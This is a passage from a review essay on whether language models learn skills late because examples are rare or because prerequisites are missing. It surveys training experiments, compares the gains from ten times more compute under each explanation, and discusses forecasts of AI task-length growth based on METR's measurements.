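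They found similar effects in a large collection of natural-language tasks. Spanish text makes up 5% of the collection and question writing 4%, while question writing in Spanish makes up 0.2%, the product of the two shares. A model trained on equal amounts of question writing and question answering, each in Spanish and English, ended with 4.1% lower loss on Spanish question writing than a model trained on that task alone, even though it saw only a quarter as many examples of it. Training on judging whether two texts match also lowered the loss on identifying a writer's stance by 11%.

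Whether skills help one another also depends on how researchers divide the data into skills. Chen and colleagues found helpful links between 97% of pairs when they divided one collection by type of instruction, 4% when they divided legal texts by source, and 43% when they divided the natural-language tasks by category. Researchers have no reason to favour one skill over another when nearly all pairs are linked or when none are.

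The researchers then built a program, Skill-It, that changes the mixture during training. It raises the share of skills the model has not yet learned and of skills that help with those. On some tasks this worked only slightly better than a fixed mix of the relevant skills. Skill-It cut training steps on the logic puzzle by 38%, compared with 36% for the fixed mix, and cut loss on Spanish questions by 5.3%, compared with 4.1%. On the ones digit, it cut steps by 59%, compared with 32%. In multi-hop training, the order of the questions mattered far more than including the shorter ones.

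Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a model with 3 billion parameters that had already trained on a trillion tokens. Training it on one billion more tokens in the mixture Skill-It chose improved its test scores more than training it on three billion tokens drawn equally from all sources. This result cannot separate the two explanations, because the new mixture changed the frequency of every skill and of its possible prerequisites at once.

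### Teaching general structure before language

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) kept the English training text the same and changed the training that came before it. They first trained a network on about 2.5 billion tokens of computer-generated logical derivations, in which each formula follows from earlier ones by a rule. Given the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion, the network had to write the next step. They then replaced the parts of the network that read and write logical symbols with untrained ones for English, and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The finished model had 254 million parameters.

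They tested it on 17 of the tasks that Liu and colleagues had written, keeping only those that at least one of their models learned to 80% accuracy. Average accuracy at the end of training was 87.4% for the network trained first on logic and 77.3% for one that started from random parameters. Networks trained first on other symbolic tasks scored 76.8% (sorting and set operations) and 80.3% (matching brackets), so the gain depended on the kind of symbolic practice.

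Cheng and colleagues report that the logic network reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the ordinary one. It's unclear how they got this figure, because the ordinary network was still below 80% at the end of training. Either it had passed 80% earlier and then fallen back, or 36 billion is the number of tokens left in the run when the logic network reached 80%.

Each skill had the same frequency in the English text in every run, so a rarity model with independent skills predicts no difference between the runs. The derivations contained no English plurals or verb endings, so the network could not have learned those parts of the language tasks from them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it learned general mechanisms, such as keeping track of what each symbol stands for. The result supports the idea that learning time depends on what a network can already do, but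 it doesn't identify any particular prerequisite. The networks that had started with logic and with brackets reached the same loss on English text, about 0.01 below that of the ordinary network, so the overall loss would not have revealed the difference between them.

### Adding examples of the late skill

The other half of the test is to raise a skill's own frequency. When researchers added invented tasks to ordinary text, each model learned the comparison task earlier when it appeared more often. This is clear evidence that frequency matters for at least one skill, but comparing two words takes few steps, and the experiment did not vary how often any prerequisite skills appeared.

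Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of one task, is another way to add examples. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used it to predict when models will be able to do a task from only a few examples. They modeled performance on the task as flat until the model's pretraining loss falls to a certain point, and rising after that. They fitted a formula for how this point shifts as the amount of fine-tuning data grows, then extrapolated to very small amounts of data.

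Their purpose was forecasting, but the shape of the shift also bears on the two explanations. If a skill is late only because examples of it are rare, enough fine-tuning should teach it to much weaker models. If it is late because a prerequisite is missing, fine-tuning should help only models that already have the prerequisite, and the shift should stop at some point however much data the researchers add. Even a clear result could be interpreted another way, because fine-tuning may bring out an ability that the model acquired in pretraining but did not use. The result would then show little about when the model learned the skill.

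### Changing frequency and structure together

One recent study changed both properties in the same kind of task. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, start from a formula that includes both causes. Suppose a share p of the training examples needs a skill that the network lacks. At each training step, those examples push the network towards the skill, and the others push in unrelated directions, so progress is proportional to p. If the network has a distance d to go, and the examples that need the skill move it along at an average rate s, the learning time is proportional to d/(p × s). Minniti and colleagues call κ = d/s the skill's conditional complexity, because it depends on what the network has already learned. This gives

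learning time ∝ κ/p

The Quantization Model is the special case in which κ is the same for all skills and never changes. A skill with a strict prerequisite has a practically infinite κ until the network learns that prerequisite.

To test the formula, they built a family tree of functions on strings of random bits. A function at the top gives the parity of two bits. Each function below combines its parent's answer with the parity of two other bits using NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. Each training example contains a bit string, a label identifying one function, and that function's answer. The network receives no information about the tree.

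The researchers trained networks on trees with two levels and varied how often the child functions came up relative to their parents. Across three runs, there were 96 children:

| Frequency of a child relative to its parent | Children learned before their parents |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

These numbers fit the formula, which predicts that a network learns a child before its parent if the child is more frequent by a larger factor than it is more complex. For example, if a child is three times as hard to learn directly as its parent, the network should learn it first once it appears more than three times as often. If the formula is right, most children were between two and five times as hard as their parents, and about a quarter were more than five times as hard.

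At a ratio of 1.1, the networks learned every parent before its children, as the prerequisite explanation predicts. This order does not show that they built the children from their parents. Minniti and colleagues calculated the loss curve they would expect if the networks reused the parents' answers, and the one they would expect if the networks learned every child directly. At this ratio the two curves were identical. At a ratio of 5, direct learning fitted the measured loss better, which suggests that the networks learned most of the children without using their parents' answers.

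In a separate run, the tree had 60 functions and more levels. Learning time was proportional to frequency raised to the power −0.98, almost exactly the 1/frequency rule. Each level of depth added about 14% to learning time, far less than the tenfold increase in data per hop in Yao and colleagues' experiment with multi-hop questions. Halving a function's frequency therefore delayed it about as much as placing it five levels deeper. Minniti and colleagues conclude that depth slows learning mildly in this task and that the run is not evidence of strict prerequisites.

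The type of task probably explains much of the difference. With NAND, knowing either input reduces the average uncertainty about the answer from 0.81 to 0.5 bits, so the loss falls as the network learns each part. The 16-bit parity task has no such partial gains. As with the staircase functions, how much harder depth makes learning depends on whether the parts are useful on their own.

Frequency did not always outweigh complexity, even with NAND. In another run, each task combined a single bit that no other task used with a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other tasks. In the task that the researchers describe in detail, the network learned the single bit by step 750 and the parity by step 12,550, even though eight tasks supplied examples of the parity. But this was a single run. Frequency also left much of the variation in learning time unexplained when all the functions were equally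 complex. With 64 separate two-bit parities, the correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80 in the main run and between −0.63 and −0.77 in four others.

In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues taught the parts without changing the data. A small transformer learned to write numbers as English words, such as "three thousand two" for 3002, from only 300 examples. The researchers wrote a short program for the task and trained a separate model whose internal steps follow it. When the transformer was also trained to match those steps, its accuracy on a broad range of numbers rose from 84.9% to 94.7%. For numbers with zeros between other digits, it rose from 61.7% to 89.0%.

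Examples of those numbers were equally common in both runs, so their frequency can't explain the improvement. However, the experiment measured how well the transformer generalised rather than how soon it learned, and the researchers had to know the right steps in advance.

### What each explanation can absorb

Rarity is consistent with the order that Liu and colleagues found, the results on injected tasks, and the near-perfect 1/frequency rule in the 60-function tree. But experiments in which a diluted mixture beat training on the target alone count against rarity as a complete explanation. Every example of a composite skill also uses its parts, so if only frequency of use mattered, no mixture could do better than the target alone. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment, where the mixture did better, a network trained only on the 16-bit parity needed each of the four short parities on 100%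 of its examples, compared with 40% in the mixture.

Someone who favors the rarity explanation could argue that only some examples count, because a network can't learn a four-bit parity from examples of the 16-bit one. But the value of an example would then depend on what the network already knows, which is the prerequisite explanation.

The rarity explanation is easier to defend for natural text. A model may run out of new things to learn from a small set of Spanish questions, and examples from related tasks would then help by adding variety. Chen and colleagues' experiments on natural-language tasks do not rule this out, so the parity experiment is stronger evidence against rarity than the Spanish questions are.

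The prerequisite explanation fits the 16-bit parity result well, and it can also account for the logic puzzle and for learning to write out numbers. But networks learned some child skills before their parents, which counts against the strict form of the explanation, and the gain on the ones digit shows that practice can help without any prerequisite. A defender could say that the researchers listed the wrong parts, and Liu and colleagues make a similar allowance for their own composites. This is reasonable, but any failed prediction could then be blamed on the list of parts unless someone checks which steps the network uses.

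The combined formula, κ/p, fits all of these results at least roughly, partly because it is so flexible. A good fit tests the formula only if researchers can estimate κ before training. They can do this for parities because they know how many bits the network has to find. In the number-writing task, Minniti and colleagues estimated κ from the trained network by counting how many groups of neurons each skill involved. They have not applied the method to natural language, and nobody has measured both κ and p for an ordinary language skill. Without those measurements, learning time alone can't separate the two explanations. By the formula, a skill with a κ of 100 that is useful on one token in a million takes as long to learn as a skill with a κ of 1 that is useful on one token in 100 million.

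## What ten times more compute buys under each explanation

Compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of text it trains on, so ten times more compute allows about 3.2 times more parameters and 3.2 times more text if both grow equally. Most formulas for rarity and compositional depth instead describe what happens when a network already large enough for the task gets ten times more text. Each mechanism therefore has two gains, one from ten times more text and a usually smaller one from ten times more compute.

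### From ten times the data to ten times the compute

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, worked out how to convert between the two. Suppose one part of a model's error falls with size as N^−β and another part falls with data as D^−γ. If the developer always divides compute C between size and data in the best way, the error that scaling can remove falls as C^−α, where

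α = 1/(1/β + 1/γ)

This exponent is always smaller than both β and γ, because extra compute must be split between a larger model and more text. The refitted scaling law has β = 0.348 and γ = 0.366, which gives α = 0.178. Ten times more compute leaves 66% of the loss that scaling can remove, whereas ten times more text for an extremely large model would leave 43%.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving a model's error takes about 90 times more training compute. That figure matches the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. The refitted exponents give about 49 times, so small changes in the fit greatly change the compute needed to halve an error.

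### Rarity: more skills, each used less often

Under the rarity explanation, ten times more data multiplies the number of skills learned by 10^(1/(1+a)) and the remaining error by 10^(−a/(1+a)), where a larger a means that skill frequencies fall more steeply from common to rare. If a = 1, the model learns 3.2 times as many skills and 32% of its error remains. If a = 0.1, which is closer to language, it learns 8.1 times as many skills but 81% of its error remains.

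In Hutter's model, the items a memorising learner gains from ten times more data are much rarer than the ones it already knew. With a = 1, it knows about 176 items after 10,000 examples, and each comes up on average once in 180 examples. After 100,000 examples it knows about 560, and the 380 or so new items each come up about once in 63,000 examples.

These gains assume that the network has room for more skills. In the Quantization Model of Michaud and colleagues, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameters, so more text doesn't teach a full network any more skills. Under Nam and colleagues' best division of compute, each network trains just long enough to learn the last skill that fits. Ten times more compute then gives 2.2 times as many skills if a = 1, leaving 46% of the error, and 3.0 times as many if a = 0.1, leaving 90%. When a = 1, the best division uses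 4.6 times as many training steps but only 2.2 times as many parameters, because the rarest skills take so long to learn.

### Chains: a constant multiple of length

At any fixed reliability, the length of task a model can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate per step. If the error rate is proportional to compute to the power −0.3, ten times more compute halves that rate and doubles the task length.

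An exponent of 0.3 for compute is probably too high if errors per step fall in proportion to the loss. In Arora and Goyal's analysis, doubling the number of skills a model can combine takes a hundred times more compute, so ten times more compute multiplies that number by only about 1.4. The refitted scaling law gives a multiple of about 1.5.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured the relation more directly by comparing models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They compared within families because the training methods there are nearly the same. Task length rose with training compute to the power of about 0.454, so ten times more compute made tasks about 2.8 times longer.

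That is well above what we would expect from the loss. One possible reason is that the average loss covers every token, while the mistakes that ruin a task may come from skills that improve faster than average. Larger models may also repair more of their mistakes. The measurement is also rough, because Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the task lengths from scores on other tests and measured the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does.

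Rarity could also set the exponent for chains. Suppose each step of a task draws on one skill, common skills are drawn more often, and the model fails whenever it has not learned the skill. The error per step is then the remaining error from the rarity model. With a = 0.1, ten times more compute leaves 90% of that error, so the length of chain the model can complete grows by only about 12%. An agent that fails mostly on unfamiliar steps would gain far less from scale than one that makes occasional slips on familiar ones.

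### Prerequisites: a constant addition of depth

If each level of a hierarchy multiplies the data requirement by m, ten times more data adds 1/log10(m) levels. With m = 25, a network learning to name the label at the top of the hierarchy gains 0.72 of a level. A network learning to predict the next token gains only 0.36 of a level, because each level then takes about m² times as much data, as Cagnetta and colleagues calculated.

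A hierarchy has a whole number of levels, so some tenfold increases add a level and others add none. With m = 25 and 25 symbols, 15,625 examples are just enough to name the labels of a two-level hierarchy. Ten times as many are still enough for only two levels, a hundred times as many for three, and a thousand times as many for four.

The extra training needed to learn one more level varies greatly between tasks, and is much smaller when the parts lower the loss by themselves. In Yao and colleagues' experiment with multi-hop questions, a tenfold increase in training questions added one hop. In Minniti and colleagues' tree of NAND functions, each level added only about 14% to the learning time. At that rate, ten times more training would add about 17 levels, though nobody has tested a tree that deep.

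### The gains side by side

The figures for rarity divide compute between size and data as Nam and colleagues do, and those for prerequisites divide it equally. The figures for step errors that follow the loss use the refitted scaling law. A multiple below 1 means the error falls.

| Mechanism and measure | Ten times more data, with a large enough network | Ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity: number of skills, a = 1 | × 3.2 | × 2.2 |
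| Rarity: number of skills, a = 0.1 | × 8.1 | × 3.0 |
| Rarity: remaining error, a = 1 | × 0.32 | × 0.46 |
| Rarity: remaining error, a = 0.1 | × 0.81 | × 0.90 |
| Chain: task length, if step errors fall with exponent 0.3 | × 2.0 | × 2.0 |
| Chain: task length, if step errors follow the loss | × 2.3 | × 1.5 |
| Prerequisites: levels, naming the label, m = 25 | + 0.72 | + 0.36 |
| Prerequisites: levels, predicting the next token, m = 25 | + 0.36 | + 0.18 |

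The last two compute figures are too low for a network that is already large enough, since its developer could use all the extra compute to train on more data.

The gain from ten times more compute depends on what makes a skill hard to learn. A rare skill requires data in proportion to its rarity, and extending the list of skills always means adding rarer ones. In a chain of steps, better reliability helps at every step, so tasks of any length benefit in the same proportion. In a stack of prerequisites, each new level multiplies the data required, so ten times more compute adds only a fixed number of levels.

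Whether growth looks like multiplying or adding depends partly on the unit. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, each extra level doubles the length of the string. Adding 0.72 of a level therefore multiplies the length by 1.64, and someone who measured only length would see it grow by a constant multiple, as it does with a chain. Cagnetta and Wyart's estimate for Shakespeare implies that ten times more text lets a model use context from about 2.3 times as far away. Steady growth in task length is therefore weak evidence for multiplied errors unless researchers also know how many of the steps depend on one another.

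### How the answer changes with the measure

Scaling looks worst when measured by loss. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has about 0.71 of loss that scaling could remove. By the refitted law, the next tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.24, and the following two lower it by 0.16 and 0.11. Michaud and colleagues found that most of the average loss in the Pythia models comes from tokens with a loss of roughly 5 to 10 bits, although tokens with almost no loss are by far the most common. A model can therefore perfect its predictions on many fairly easy tokens without changing the average much.

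The same improvement looks much larger when measured by task length. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the length of task a model can complete grows hyperbolically as its accuracy per step approaches 100%. At 80% accuracy per step, a model has about a 50% chance of completing three steps. For the same chance of success, the length rises to between six and seven steps at 90% accuracy, about 69 at 99%, and about 690 at 99.9%. On a test of single steps, the gain from 99% to 99.9% would be 0.9 percentage points.

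Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible at a tolerable failure rate. The first eventually gains little from larger models, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, while the second keeps benefiting.

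They turn this into a general test by comparing two developers. One increases its spending on compute exponentially, while the other has a fixed budget and gains only from better hardware and algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit. On a smoothly growing measure without a limit, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The gap therefore closes on loss and on the success rate for any fixed task, but it persists on the number of skills and the length of tasks, which grow as powers of compute, and on depth, which grows as the logarithm of compute.

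The gap can take a long time to close, however. When Fogelson and colleagues applied a stylised version of this comparison to METR's data, the gap in success on tasks of a given length first widened and then narrowed. In chess, the gap has closed. Engines may keep improving with more compute, but a cheap smartphone can already beat a world champion, so further improvement doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people.

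The number of tasks that become possible gives yet another ranking. With isolated facts, each new skill lets the model answer one more kind of question. With chains, the number depends on how long the useful tasks are. As an invented example, suppose an agent can do one-hour tasks, the length of task it can do doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and most of the valuable tasks take 40 hours. Five increases bring it to 32 hours and make few valuable tasks possible, and the sixth makes most of them possible.

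When skills build on prerequisites, one more level can open up many more tasks. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, each extra hop multiplied the number of possible questions by 20 but the number of training questions needed by only ten. The model could answer about two questions for every one in its training data at two hops, four at three hops and eight at four. Depth therefore has the slowest returns of the three mechanisms in levels gained, even though its returns in questions answered rise with each hop.

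### Cheaper ways to get the same gain

For a rare skill, the obvious alternative to scaling up is to add more examples of it. If a fact is useful on one token in a billion, a run on 200 billion tokens contains about 200 chances to learn it. Ten times more text would provide about 2,000 chances but require another 1.8 trillion tokens. Adding 1,800 passages of 100 tokens about the fact would provide as many chances with only 180,000 more tokens. The extra 1.8 trillion tokens could hold that many passages for each of ten million such facts.

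The comparison holds only if the developer knows which facts are missing and the network has room for them. The networks in Huang and colleagues' regression setting were already full. Examples of one fact do not help the network learn another, so the amount of this substitute needed grows in proportion to the number of skills.

When a skill depends on a chain of steps, a developer can make the steps more reliable directly or add checking. An agent that repairs half of its mistakes can do tasks twice as long. If step errors fall in proportion to the loss, getting the same gain from pretraining would take 49 to 90 times more compute. Better checking also helps with every task that uses the same kinds of steps, unlike extra training examples of a rare fact.

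Extra compute can extend the tasks an agent completes much further when the agent checks each step than when it checks only the final result. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate per step and a perfect test of the final result. With one attempt, it completes 69 steps half the time. With ten independent attempts, it succeeds at least once half the time on tasks of about 270 steps, and with a hundred attempts on about 495. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds a roughly constant 200 to 225 steps instead of multiplying the length. If the agent could test each step perfectly and retry it once, its error rate would fall to 0.01% per step, and it could complete about 6,900 steps half the time. Real checks are less reliable and repeated mistakes are rarely independent, but even a poor check on each step can help more than many complete attempts.

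Schaeffer and colleagues tested the Pythia models on 128 school mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. With one attempt, their fitted curve levelled off at a success rate of about 14% however much compute went into pretraining. With about a hundred attempts the ceiling disappeared, and the exponent for compute rose from 0.12 at one attempt to 0.375 at 10,000. Extra attempts therefore raised the score and also increased the gain from further pretraining. In practice, someone still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a sum but hard for an essay.

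When a skill is learned late because it builds on a stack of prerequisites, a curriculum and written steps can substitute for more compute. Yao and colleagues' curriculum reduced the number of questions needed and slowed its growth with each added hop. Going from three hops to four took ten times as many questions without the curriculum, but only 2.5 times as many with it. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about two and a half hops instead of one. This estimate is based on only two data points and leaves out the shorter questions used earlier in the curriculum.

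Extra compute helps more when the model writes out its work, because this turns a task that needs depth into a sequence of steps. Ten times more compute then multiplies the number of steps the model can complete, rather than adding a fixed number. This works only if the model can do the individual steps and choose the right ones. A developer who has written solutions to train on has already identified the prerequisites. A larger training run can sometimes find them without written solutions, but this takes much more compute.

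### Whether the exponents stay constant

All of these gains depend on the next tenfold increase resembling the last one. For the rarity explanation, Hutter showed that the error after P examples comes mostly from items whose frequency is about 1/P. The slope of a learning curve therefore reflects the items the model is currently learning, while the next tenfold gain depends on items up to ten times rarer. The existing curve doesn't show how frequent those items are, and their frequencies may fall much faster, as Smith and colleagues found for narrow scholarly fields. With an exponent of 3, a model given ten times more data would learn 2.2 times as many items and still have 22% of its error, which is very different from the result for a = 0.1.

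The evidence from language models is also less uniform than a single exponent implies. Michaud and colleagues left out the largest Pythia model they tested, which did not fit the trend, when they measured their exponent of 0.083 for model size. Hutter found that the noise in a single learning curve grows relative to the error as data increases, so one run may not reveal a change in slope.

For chains, the main danger is error that compute does not remove. In an invented example, an agent's error rate is 1%, of which 0.1 percentage points come from ambiguous instructions or faulty tools, and the rest halves with each tenfold increase in compute. The chain length it completes half the time then grows from 69 steps to 126, 213, 326 and 443. The first increase multiplies the length by 1.8 and the fourth by only 1.4, and the length can never exceed about 690 steps. At the start, this agent would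 be hard to distinguish from one whose chain length doubles with every increase.

Whitfill and colleagues found a hint of such a slowdown. Their models covered about four orders of magnitude in compute, and a straight line on a logarithmic plot fitted them well, but task length levelled off slightly at the top. This was probably partly because all the Llama 3.1 models had trained on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. Correcting for this improved the straight line's fit, but a curve with a falling exponent still fitted slightly better. They describe this as weak evidence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* notes another reason for caution, since real models do not keep a constant accuracy per step over a long task.

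Schaeffer and colleagues tested how far ahead such fits can predict by fitting their formula to Pythia models that used less compute and predicting the one that used the most. The predictions became reliable, and the fitted exponents stable, only when the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 100 of the target's compute. The ceiling of 14% also shows the risk of extrapolating, since later language models solve most school mathematics problems at the first attempt. Extrapolating over one tenfold increase is therefore much safer than over four, and safest within a single family of models.

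The prerequisite explanation assumes that each level multiplies the training required by the same factor, m. Nobody has measured m for natural language, and it may differ between levels. A model that must answer immediately can also have too few layers to handle deeper compositions, and ten times more text would then add no depth until its developer also added layers.

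## How the two explanations enter forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress seldom mention rarity or prerequisites, but many of their arguments depend on one or the other. Those who expect a slowdown usually look at loss, which falls slowly if each new skill is rarer than the last. Those who expect progress to speed up usually look at task length and argue that long tasks draw on a limited set of skills.

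### Diminishing returns

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by Ord, starts from loss curves that OpenAI published in 2020, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Ord points out that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute required grew as the 20th power of the desired quality.

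Progress has still been fast because developers have increased compute quickly. The essay uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that each year training compute grew about fourfold and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result to about a third. Together these multiply effective compute by about twelve a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes between five and six years.

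The million-fold figure makes scaling look less effective than it is, because the 2020 formula has no term for the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The refitted scaling law includes that term, and under it about 49 times more compute would halve the part of the loss that scaling can remove. This is still a large increase, and it is what we would expect from the rarity explanation if frequencies fall slowly from the most common skills to the rarest.

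The argument is weaker for tasks with many steps, where a modest fall in the error rate can double the length of task a model completes. The Forethought essay acknowledges that the practical value of AI systems may grow much faster than technical measures of their quality.

*Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short post on Gwern's website, proposes that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known power laws predict, since scaling has always brought smaller gains for each extra unit of compute. Ord's figures come from the power law itself, so they are not evidence of diminishing returns by this definition. Rarity could produce such a shortfall if the list of skills ran out, as the vocabulary did in the book that Hutter used.

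Further scaling can become less useful even while the power law holds. Models learn skills roughly in order of how much each skill improves prediction, which is not the order in which people need them. If the next tenfold increase in text mostly teaches a model about minor characters in obscure television series, the loss will fall as predicted, but few users will notice. Scaling laws also assume that additional text resembles the text already used. A developer that has trained on most of the good books and articles must use other kinds of text for the next tenfold increase.

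### The long tail of things to learn

The case that scaling will keep working also depends on rarity. If the list of rare facts and methods is long enough, a model can always learn something more from additional text. Even text with no new ideas helps, because it repeats the rarest facts and methods often enough for the model to learn them.

For this to work, the rare items must matter a good deal in total. One reason to expect it is that knowledge branches. Plants divide into families, families into genera and genera into species, and there is more to say at each level. Suppose each topic has b subtopics, which together matter r times as much for prediction as the topic itself. Level ℓ of the tree then has b^ℓ topics, each with a frequency proportional to (r/b)^ℓ. A topic at that level has a rank k of roughly b^ℓ in the whole list, so

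f_k ∝ k^−(1+a), where a = −log r/log b

This is the power law that the rarity models assume. With ten subtopics per topic, the returns depend on r as follows:

| Weight of the subtopics relative to their topic (r) | a | Error left after ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 32% |

If r is small, a model soon learns nearly everything that matters, and further scaling improves it little. If r is above 1, most of what remains to be learned consists of details too rare for any training run to teach. The loss of the smaller Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, which would correspond to an r of about 0.83. That measurement covers only six models, so it is weak evidence about the topics that the largest runs are now reaching.

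In this account, a deeper topic is a more detailed one. A species lies several levels down the tree, but recalling a fact about it still takes a single look-up. Branching therefore explains why there are so many rare things to learn, but it doesn't mean that any of them requires a long chain of steps or has to be learned before another.

How soon a model learns the late skills depends on how fast compute grows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that limits on chips, investment, energy and recruitment could slow the growth of the inputs to AI progress. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase in compute takes 1.7 years. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year (an invented figure), it would take 5.7 years, and a skill that needed that increase would take more than three times as long to arrive. This would be true whether facts, chains or prerequisites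 had been holding the skill back, so the slowdown would not show which was responsible.

### How measured task length has moved

Forecasters who focus on task length mostly use METR's estimates of the length of task that a model completes half the time. The human time for each task, as *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. That review and METR's own tables of 2026 give these values:

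| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR first reported that this length doubled about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical model, which lowered the estimated lengths for recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% correction equals little more than a month of progress.

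A bigger problem is that the tasks have become too easy. In May 2026, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had, so the last value in the table is only a lower limit. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

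### What a steady doubling time can show

A steady doubling time shows that developers as a group have kept improving their models at a steady rate on tasks of this kind, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using ten times more compute, because algorithms, training data and training methods changed at the same time.

A rough calculation suggests how much these other changes matter. Whitfill and colleagues found that, within a family of models, task length grew with compute to the power of about 0.454. If compute grows fourfold a year, task length should then grow about 1.9-fold. If effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data, grows twelvefold a year, task length should grow about 3.1-fold. That is close to the 3.3-fold yearly growth implied by a doubling every seven months, but a doubling every four months means eightfold growth. With the same exponent,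 effective compute would have to grow nearly a hundredfold a year to produce that. The exponent and the growth rates are all uncertain, but the recent pace probably also reflects changes in how developers train models for long tasks.

AI systems may now be contributing to this pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very uncertain about that figure.

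Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The estimate also depends on which models it covers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, notes that the speed-up was about 1.7-fold in an earlier Anthropic document and 1.9-fold once METR included newer internal models. With public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

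Equal proportional increases in task length may not reflect equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models progressed through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the doubling time over that period probably overstates how fast their underlying ability grew.

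### Whether longer tasks need fewer new skills

The AI Futures Project expects the length of tasks AI can complete to grow faster than exponentially, even if AI doesn't speed up research. The group's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that people manage large projects by dividing them into smaller goals, using general abilities such as planning, learning new skills and choosing which skill to use. The group expects a model to need more new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to tasks of a hundred thousand years.

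Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, made a similar argument on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said going from a hundred-year task to a 500-year task takes "fewer extra skills" than going from one minute to five, because better planning and error correction help with many steps of a long task. A comment under *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* describes the skills as a loop of dividing the task, attempting a part, and then moving on, retrying or revising the plan.

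The group's model turns this into a number, r, the factor by which the effort for each doubling shrinks. (This r has nothing to do with the weight of subtopics.) It measures effort in tenfold increases of effective compute. If the first doubling takes x of these, n doublings take

x × (1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

With an invented x of 0.5, the totals are:

| r | 4 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Unlimited length |
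|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10 | never |

The three cases are hard to tell apart after four doublings, but they imply very different futures. Lifland told AXRP that his first model used 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable. He now gives about 90% weight to a wide range of values below 1, which he sets mainly by his intuition about how hard various increases in length are.

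In the chain formula, r is 1 if each doubling of compute cuts the error per step by the same proportion. Error correction could make r smaller. Repairing 90% of mistakes lets an agent do tasks ten times longer, and repairing 99% lets it do tasks a hundred times longer. Task length would have no limit if the repair rate reached 100% at some finite amount of compute, but growth would stay exponential if each increase in compute halved the unrepaired mistakes. Exponential growth seems more likely if the remaining mistakes concern rare situations, because even rarer ones would remain after those were handled.

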